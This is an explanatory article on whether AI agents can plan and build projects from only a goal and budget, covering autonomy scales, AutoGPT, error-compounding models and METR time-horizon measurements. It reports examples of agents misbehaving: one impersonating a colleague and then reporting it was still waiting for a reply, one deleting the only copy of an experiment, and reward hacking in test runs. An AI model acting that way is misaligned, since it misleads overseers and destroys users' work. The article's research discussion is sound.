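# Can AI Systems Plan and Build Complex Projects When a Human Sets Only the Goal and the Budget?

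## What the human keeps and what the AI takes over

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. Since 2023 developers have built agents that write software, search the web, send messages and spend money. Some developers hope that a person will set the goal and the budget and keep the power to stop the work, while agents do everything else. The evidence on how near this is is mixed. By late 2026 agents could finish software tasks that take a human expert about a week, but all 15 businesses that leading models started in one trial lost money.

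Suppose a person gives AI agents a single instruction, to build and launch a booking service for hair salons and spend no more than 20,000 dollars, and then does nothing unless something looks wrong. The person chooses the goal, sets the budget, and holds a stop switch, which is any way for someone with authority to halt the work at once, such as a button that shuts the agents down. None of the three requires knowing how to write software or run a company, which is much of the appeal.

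Six tasks pass to the agents:

1. Interpreting the goal. "Hair salons" could mean one-chair shops or national chains, and "launch" could mean a working web page or fifty paying customers. The instruction leaves both open, so the agent has to decide.
2. Decomposition, which means turning a broad goal into tasks small enough to carry out and check: a calendar that refuses double bookings, a payment page, a privacy notice, a list of salons to contact.
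3. Obtaining resources. The agent buys a web address and server space, opens an account with a payment company and perhaps hires a freelance designer.
4. Carrying out the work, from the code to the emails.
5. Checking it. Some checks take seconds, such as having two test customers try for the same slot. Finding out whether salon owners like the service takes weeks.
6. Recovering from failure. The payment company rejects the application, or an update wipes out a day's bookings, or a month passes and nobody signs up. The agent must notice, find the cause and change the plan with whatever money remains.

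Reports that an AI ran a project by itself may leave out which of the six a person did. A founder who picks the customers, opens the bank account and tells the agent what went wrong has kept interpretation, resources and recovery, which may well be the hard parts.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text, so it needs surrounding software, called a harness, to do something like buy a web address. The harness sends the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a request to use one tool, such as one that checks whether an address is available. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back, and the model picks its next action. The loop continues until the model marks the work as complete, the harness reaches a limit on time or money, or a person intervenes.

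The record grows with every turn, but a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. A project that runs for weeks produces far more text than fits, so the harness has the model write notes to files and read them back later, and may replace older parts of the record with summaries. The model loses whatever the notes leave out. If no note from the third day mentions that the payment company refused the application, the agent may apply again on the tenth.

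Another way around the limit is to use sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts and gives part of the work. Each sub-agent has its own context window, so one can read a payment company's whole manual and return a single paragraph. The main agent then works from that paragraph alone.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran many models through the same tests, shows how much the harness matters. It tested GPT-4.1 in two different harnesses on 165 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. The scores were almost equal, at 50.3% and 49.7%, but the first run cost 110 dollars and the second 74. Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% in the more expensive harness, for 1,686 dollars, and 64.8% in the other, for 666 dollars, although the cheaper run also used a higher reasoning setting. So 20,000 dollars can buy quite different amounts of work, depending on software that the person paying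 may never look at.

### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers were grading automation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and cites the levels of driving automation as a later success. It takes its scale for AI agents from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and names each level after the user's remaining role.

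| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | In the booking service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans; the agent acts on request or after approval | The person designs the service and asks for pieces of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any point | The person writes to salons while the agent builds the calendar |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | The agent asks which kind of salon matters most |
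| 4 | Approver | The agent returns only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential step | The person supplies a bank login and signs off a large payment |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off | The person watches, or doesn't |

Judged by the controls left to the person, this arrangement belongs at level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user has only an emergency off-switch. Researchers dispute whether such a switch is enough. The scale does not mention a budget, which acts as a crude automatic stop because the work ends when the money runs out.

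In practice, the booking service would probably drop to level 4 occasionally. A payment company may want a real person's proof of identity before opening an account, and a landlord or supplier may want a human signature. An agent that comes back twice for such things has still done nearly all of the six tasks, so counting that as failure would be pedantic. But if it comes back every afternoon to ask what to build next, it is at level 3 or below, because the person is doing the interpreting again.

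Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can turn a weak agent into a level 5 agent by removing the user's controls, but that doesn't ensure the agent can produce a working booking service. To connect autonomy with capability, they propose an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent with no help. If it reaches the mark, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a standby user begins to give approvals and refusals, as at level 4, then advice, as at level 3, and so on down until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. This can take a lot of testing, because an agent that belongs at level 1 has to go through the tasks five times. But it measures how much help the agent needs, which a person with 20,000 dollars would want to know. An ordinary benchmark records only how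 often the agent succeeded.

The same separation explains why sources seem to disagree about whether level 5 agents exist. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and scales, fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Yet Feng and colleagues had already listed two examples by June 2025: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. One scale in the survey reserves its top level for systems that can perform all tasks without oversight, while Feng and colleagues give their top level to any system whose user has no say in its work, however narrow that work is. Neither of their examples has to win customers or deal with suppliers.

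They are also doubtful about building such agents. In most cases, they write, the risks may outweigh the benefits, because small errors can pile up with nobody there to catch them. They make exceptions for closed environments, where mistakes cannot reach the outside world, and for work so complicated that the user's interventions would make the result worse. A booking service with real customers is plainly not a closed environment, and it is hard to see how most modest business ideas could be that complicated.

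### AutoGPT and the million-dollar test

People tried giving AI only a goal and a budget almost as soon as the models allowed it. On 30 March 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Edinburgh developer Toran Bruce Richards posted a free program that became known as AutoGPT. He wrote in the README, the instructions that come with the code, that it "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". By default, the user had to authorise every action by typing a short phrase, but a continuous mode ran without approval until the user pressed Ctrl+C. A user who chose that mode and capped spending on the OpenAI account set only the goal and the budget, and could still stop the program.

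The README called continuous mode potentially dangerous and warned that the program might do poorly in complex, real-world business. It asked users to share their results if the program did well.

A rival program began with the same ambition. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reports that the Seattle investor Yohei Nakajima noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run a fully autonomous company. He built a prototype, which a friend named BabyAGI, and then concluded that it would work better as an agent for particular tasks than as a founder. The original version did not carry out its own proposals, and other developers added that ability.

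AutoGPT did act, and its design was simple. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* describes each agent as having a starting prompt, a set of possible actions, a message history and a workspace for files. Before acting, the agent could send its proposal back to the model and ask whether the action was good or bad, and why. The model was therefore checking its own proposals and could easily approve its own mistakes. Users found that the program invented facts, ran up bills and got stuck in loops, repeating sub-tasks because it had lost track of what it had already done.

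*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), published that November, provided the clearest measurement. It contains 466 questions that are simple but tedious for people. One of the easiest is to find how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial for acne, according to a US government website. Level 1 questions generally take no more than five steps, level 2 questions take between five and ten, and level 3 questions can take any number. One of the paper's authors worked on AutoGPT, so the test was unlikely to be biased against it.

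| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with tools that a person selected | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Human annotators | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

On the middle level, AutoGPT scored lower than GPT-4 alone. On the easiest level it scored higher, but GPT-4 scored twice as high as AutoGPT when a person chose the tools. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way AutoGPT called the model caused the poor results, and they wanted a new evaluation. Still, people needed only 7 to 18 minutes per question on average, and an agent that fails at tasks this short is not ready to manage a business.

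Agents improved quickly on these questions. AutoGPT scored a little under 5% overall when its results are weighted by the number of questions at each level. By 2025, the best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* answered about 65% of the 165 public questions. The two sets of questions are not identical, but the difference between them does not explain such a large gap. The later score shows competence at short jobs with one correct answer, which covers some of the carrying out and very little of the other five tasks.

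In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed replacing Alan Turing's famous test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. The new test would give an AI 100,000 dollars and see whether it could turn the money into a million. Fortune (2023) listed the steps: devise an original product, write a plan for selling it online, find manufacturers and put the item on sale. According to a quotation in Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money*, the aim was to learn whether a machine is "capable of making a meaningful impact in the world".

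Suleyman's proposal covers all six tasks, and a bank balance is hard to dispute. But it is both too strict and too coarse a measure of the arrangement. A booking service that works, stays within budget and slowly gains customers would be a success for the person who ordered it but would fail his standard, which few human founders would meet either. A product with mediocre management could pass through luck. The final balance also doesn't show whether a failed agent misread the market, overpaid a supplier or never noticed that its shop was offline. Experimenters who have since given agents real money have had to read the logs to find that out.

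In January 2026, Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, repeated the challenge but added that the agent must make the money legally (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*). Without that requirement, an agent that made the money through fraud would pass.

Researchers on catastrophic risk watch this ability because of the same worry on a larger scale. A system that can plan, fund and repair a useful project could do the same for a harmful one, without recruiting people who might refuse or talk. According to the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the safety frameworks that Anthropic and DeepMind had in place in 2024 and 2025 treated an AI's ability to complete certain long tasks alone, such as generating its own revenue, as a threshold for greater risk. Feng and colleagues think a simple pass or fail is the wrong way to apply such a threshold.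 An agent that can earn money only after a user clicks "approve" is, for practical purposes, about as dangerous as one that needs no click. The software also does little to distinguish harmful goals from useful ones. Within days of AutoGPT's release, somebody told a copy to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted rude remarks about people on Twitter, but got no further.

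## Theory: how errors add up and what a vague goal leaves out

Building the booking service might take an agent a thousand steps, and many of them depend on earlier ones. For example, the payment page needs an account with the payment company, which may want to see a working website first. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p if every earlier step has succeeded, and that one failure ruins the project. The chance of completing two steps is then p × p, and the chance for n steps is p^n.

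Under this rule, even an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of completing 1,000 steps without an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at 99% per step, the chance drops below one half after 69 steps.

If checks catch and repair nine errors in ten, only one step in 10,000 does lasting damage, and the chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises to about 90%. An agent that made a tenth as many errors and repaired none would have the same chance. Detection and repair therefore matter as much as skill, and they may be easier to add, since running a set of tests after each change costs little.

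Nine in ten is optimistic for current agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. Agents still solved the task after that mistake in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed it. Software agents solved the task 72% of the time after a mistake because failing tests exposed the problem, even though the agents' own reasoning overlooked it in 76% of cases. Agents operating a computer usually noticed that something was wrong, but they solved the task only 19% of the time and had less feedback to show whether a fix had worked.

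Putting those shares into the 1,000-step calculation roughly shows their effect. The middle rows are approximate because Rahman and colleagues counted rescued runs, while the calculation is based on repaired errors.

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 1,000 steps at 99.9% each |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 19%, as in computer use | 44% |
| 72%, as in software | 76% |
| 90% | 90% |

Agents also ignore evidence they already have. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which agents repaired their errors and succeeded. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to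 find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

The formula p^n assumes that every error is final, but an error like that one stays in the work for a while before it ruins the project. Wang and colleagues model this with made-up numbers. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an error already in the work has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. With no repairs, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error, about 60% survive.

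Splitting a task into steps can remove that chance of repair. According to *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long puzzles and algorithms, running every step in complete isolation makes local errors irreversible because no memory carries over between steps. A main agent that gives each sub-agent only a narrow assignment risks the same problem.

### The half-life model

Steps are awkward to count, since one command can change a single file or hundreds. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measures a task by the time t that a human would need for it. He assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that time. The agent then completes the task with probability 2^(−t/h), where the half-life h is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability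 of success.

If the half-life is 40 hours, roughly the length of software task that the best agents could finish by late 2026, the model predicts that an agent would succeed on 80% of tasks that are about 13 hours long and 99% of tasks that are about 35 minutes long. It would complete a 160-hour project, a month's work for one person, about 6% of the time. These figures are calculated from the model, not measured.

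Ord used results from the research organisation METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks, many of them in software. His curve has one adjustable number and fitted the results about as well as METR's curve, which has two. It also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be 32% of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

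A constant hazard fitted the human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded. Humans may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the figures may mix strong and weak performers, so that the results on the longest tasks mainly reflect the strong ones.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after a new analysis of METR's data. That analysis used a more flexible curve, which in terms of the half-life is 2^(−(t/h)^k). When k is 1 the hazard is constant, when k is below 1 it declines as the task goes on, and when k is above 1 it rises. The estimates for AI models clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was 0.37. For an agent that succeeds half the time at 40 hours, the change has large effects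 at both ends:

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| Success on a 160-hour project | 6% | 20% |

Long projects therefore look more feasible, and short jobs that need near-certain success look less feasible. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than even the flexible curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", which is a problem because much useful work needs that level of reliability.

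Nine months later, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that curves of this kind cannot establish a declining hazard. For example, half of the tasks at every length might be easy, with a half-life of 160 hours, and half hard, with a half-life of 10 hours. The hazard is constant within each group. Across all the tasks, 27% of attempts fail in the first ten hours, but only 7% of the attempts still going at 40 hours fail in the next ten. The hazard seems to decline because most attempts at hard tasks have failed by then. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

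Zhao gets around the problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at 10-hour tasks as once at a 20-hour task. If agents succeed at both 10-hour tasks more often, they must be more likely to fail in the second ten hours of the long task than in a fresh 10-hour task, so the hazard rises. In METR's data, no model showed a clear decline in hazard. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the hazard seemed to rise. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

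Zhao's test assumes that a 20-hour task is like a 10-hour task that goes on longer, and METR's data cannot confirm this. Longer tasks may be harder for agents than the human time suggests. The dispute matters more for deciding what to fix than for predicting the average success rate. Frequent checks and fresh starts should help a great deal if early errors make later work more likely to fail, but if long tasks are just harder, an agent needs more skill.

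### Long tasks compared with matched short ones

One way to distinguish between these explanations is to test the same agent on a long task and on its parts. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no experiments, proposes a method. The tester divides the task into stages, starts the agent at each stage from a correct state, and multiplies the success rates to predict how often the agent will complete the whole task. For example, an agent that makes each of four repairs with probability 80% should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it does, the long task is harder than a single repair only because it contains more of them.

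Suppose that the agent completes all four only 10% of the time. Peng and colleagues define the "horizon residual" as the natural logarithm of the ratio of predicted to actual success, here ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4. A residual of zero means that actual success matched the prediction from the short tasks, and a positive residual means that the agent did worse than predicted. It may have done worse because its earlier edits damaged the code or because a long record distracted it. The residual doesn't identify the cause, so a tester would have to change one thing at a time, for example by clearing the agent's history or repairing the code between stages.

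Peng and colleagues found no study that had carried out the whole procedure, but some had done parts of it. In ChainSWE, a test with 100 chains of software bugs, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. This is good evidence that an agent's own work can make later work harder. In SWE-Milestone, another software test, agents scored roughly 80% or more on separate milestones and 38% at best when they worked through them continuously. That gap is harder to interpret because nobody multiplied the separate scores along each chain, and ordinary compounding could account for some of it.

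Another test had the opposite result. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 jobs on simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record. Multiplying the success rates on single jobs predicted that agents would complete 41% of the 20-job chains, but they completed 74%, a residual of about −0.6.

Part of the reason is lenient grading. The test checked only the last job and the earlier results that later jobs needed, so an agent could skip or botch some of the other work and still pass. Wan and colleagues also think a model that handles the start of a chain usually handles the later jobs too, so the separate failure rates shouldn't be multiplied as if they were independent.

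The two results are compatible. Errors compound when later work depends on earlier work, as it does when agents keep editing the same code, and much less when little else depends on the mistake. In the booking service, a fault in the calendar would affect everything built on it, while a clumsy email to one salon would lose one customer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reasonably treats the assumption that errors compound independently as a baseline, not a confirmed law. The evidence it reviews suggests that runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, partly because models make more errors after making earlier ones.

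### What a goal and a budget leave out

These calculations all assume that somebody can tell whether a step succeeded. An instruction as short as the one for the booking service often leaves this unclear. An agent could obey every word while inventing customer reviews, storing card numbers carelessly and signing a two-year lease in the person's name.

Economists and lawyers have studied this problem in contracts for decades, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to AI. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Hardly anyone can write one in practice. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. People cannot foresee every situation, describing them all would cost too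 much, and a court could not verify some of the facts. Sometimes people also leave gaps deliberately because they expect to renegotiate when they know more.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that gaps in an AI's instructions are as routine as gaps in contracts between people, and that careful drafting will not remove them. In an example they borrow from earlier work, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It knocks over a vase in its path because doing so doesn't reduce the reward. A human mover with the same pay and instructions walks around the vase, because the law may make the mover pay for breakages, customers stop hiring movers who break things, and most people would feel ashamed. Law and custom in effect add terms to the contract that neither side wrote down.

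A longer list of rules would not be a substitute, because the mover has to predict what other people would condemn in each situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients need urgently, the mover should probably let the vase break, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to those patients.

Employees in human firms can also fill gaps in their instructions by asking questions. A manager who tells an employee to launch a service by spring expects questions about prices and customers, and both treat the first instruction as a draft. A person who provides only a goal and a budget has given up most of this exchange.

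The budget also leaves a gap, since it limits what the agent can spend but not the harm it can do. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses an agent whose task ends when its resources run out, while the person it works for goes on bearing the losses. Such an agent can prefer gambles that the person would refuse. With 300 dollars left, it might sell salons yearly subscriptions to a feature that it may never finish. If the plan fails, the agent stops and the person owes the refunds. The paper proves this only for agents that maximise a reward, and language models may not behave that way.

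### Goodhart's law

An obvious remedy is to make the goal more precise, for example "fifty paying salons by June". This runs into Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, lists four ways in which this happens. In the booking service they could look like this:

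- Regressional: the agent picks the sales plan with the best early figures, and part of that lead was luck.
- Extremal: a few dozen sign-ups usually mean that salons like the service, but 5,000 in a week probably mean that something has gone wrong.
- Causal: happy salons renew their subscriptions, so the agent makes cancelling difficult, which increases renewals without making anyone happier.
- Adversarial: the agent pays a marketer for each sign-up, and the marketer invents salons.

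El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how common very large gaps are between the measure and the goal. If they are common enough, an agent searching for the highest score will tend to find a service that scores well but falls far short of the goal, instead of an excellent one.

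Omissions from the goal do more harm when resources are limited. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several things and an agent whose goal mentions only some of them. Under certain conditions, an agent that keeps optimising makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad. Intuitively, money and effort are scarce, so the agent takes them from whatever the goal omits. In the booking service, it might take them from security and customer support first. In the model, letting the person update the goal along the way can lead to better results, which is a formal argument for having the agent ask the person questions as it works.

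Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield relay economists' argument that paying teachers according to test scores encourages them to teach to the test, so a fixed salary may work better. By the same logic, a person who adds a sales target to a vague goal may get a worse service than one who leaves the goal vague.

### What models trained on human text already know

Much of this theory describes a machine that has no information except its reward. That fairly described many AI systems in 2018, but a language model has also learned from contracts, court rulings, complaints about spam and advice on good manners. If told to carry boxes across a room, it would very likely avoid the vase without being told to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI that could predict what a community would condemn, and training on human text seems to have provided much of that ability. A short instruction therefore gives a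 current model far more information than it would give the robot in their example.

This is a strong reply, but an agent that has learned a norm can still fail to recognize when it applies. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the test scored the run as solved. Any current model would presumably classify destroying someone's only copy as wrong, but this agent didn't check whether another copy existed. Unsafe actions were uncommon (65 across 2,518 runs), but three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% the agent never acknowledged a risk.

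An agent also can't learn from training on text what one particular person wants. It has to ask or guess whether this founder prefers slow growth to debt, or would be embarrassed by pushy advertising, because those preferences aren't written down anywhere. In theory, an agent that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to welcome their input. The same idea underlies the off-switch game, a model of when a machine would let a person turn it off.

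In practice, agents seem inclined to guess rather than ask. Wan and colleagues found 18 chains in their test whose short instructions left out steps that the grader checked, and no model passed any of them. The agents could ask for clarification or report that they were stuck, but in 1,710 attempts they did so eight times. They had little reason to, since the scoring counted stopping to ask as a failure. A person who wants questions would probably have to request them in the instruction and then be available to answer.

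## Controlled tests with automatically checked results

Testers usually avoid vague goals. They write exact instructions, supply every file and tool, and have a program check the result. Such tests leave out much of what the booking service would require, but other people can repeat them, and they show how long a task an agent can handle.

The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, which supplied the data for the half-life model. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, and engineers and businesspeople constantly repost its chart.

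### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure with three steps:

1. Timing people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
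2. Running the agent. The agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A program scores the results. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, which means meeting the measure of success without doing the intended work, and correct the scores.
3. Fitting a curve. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to predict the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

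The curve uses the logarithm of the task's length, so it can be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b). Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, b is about 1. When b is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures). An agent with a 40-hour horizon and the same b would complete 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour projects. The half-life model with a constant hazard gave 6% for those projects.

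METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work by how long it would take a person, not how long the agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent can run for a week without completing anything. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" excludes work that many people could do at once, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault.

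The agent's even chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average, and its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating every task until one attempt worked would therefore raise its success rate from about half to roughly two thirds, and somebody would have to recognise which attempt had worked. A person with 20,000 dollars can't count on getting a success by paying for more attempts.

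The human in the comparison is a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer on the first day of a job. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert needs. The horizon also does not cover every kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth but different horizons outside the original software and research tasks, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score.

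### From minutes to hours

In early 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured several models. The table also includes figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published soon after the model's release.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
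| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had human times for just five of those and estimates for the rest. Collecting more human times would take a lot of expert work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, even if nobody failed. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

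With so few hard tasks, the analyst's choices have more effect on the estimated horizons. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% when METR changed the tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

The rate of growth seems more reliable than any single horizon. In METR's original chart, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. With the larger set of tasks, it doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

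METR also ignores failed human attempts when it averages the times. If half the people give up on a "four-hour" task, it is probably harder than four hours suggests. METR suspects that its times are too long, which would make the horizons too high, but accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

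Equal steps on the chart may not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The estimated difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the improvement from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in this easier range. Later gains were harder to achieve, so the chart understates them.

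### METR's update of November 2026

METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It assesses how well public models can do work that might speed up AI research. The new task set includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old tasks.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, states that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish, called their time horizon, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This rate lies between METR's two earlier estimates for recent years, so growth has continued without clearly speeding up. The one-week figure is rough. The uncertainty interval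 for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from less than half its estimated horizon to more than five times it, and it is harder to time people on longer tasks.

The update also included two tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

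These results deserve some caution because two tasks are a small sample and METR's staff, who design tests professionally, probably have a high standard. A verdict of "not useful" also doesn't show whether a design was close to useful or far from it. But deciding what a good test should measure is a lot like deciding what "launch" should mean for the booking service, which a founder would want an agent to do well.

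Training may explain part of the gap. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts, so they need a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A program can check code or maths answers millions of times, but it can't quickly check whether a research direction was worth choosing. As Newsroom America notes, this kind of training has driven the gains in coding and maths but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Automatically scored tests therefore measure agents on the kind of work they are easiest to train for. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied agent testing, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

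### Software projects that take people weeks

Other researchers have built tests out of whole projects. In *SWE-Marathon* (June 2026), Desai, Hu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks that the researchers estimated would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours each. The tasks include building a payment service that works like Stripe, writing a C compiler, copying the workplace chat program Slack and training a small language model to follow instructions better.

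The instructions describe the result and leave the method to the agent. Most tasks include some tests that the agent can run as it works, but stricter hidden tests determine the score. For example, the compiler has to match an established compiler in 896 comparisons. For the Slack copy, another agent also clicks through the finished program, because ordinary tests can miss a confusing screen.

Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese models. An average run used 27.2 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of all tokens, because the harness resends the record of the run at every step. Every combination solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

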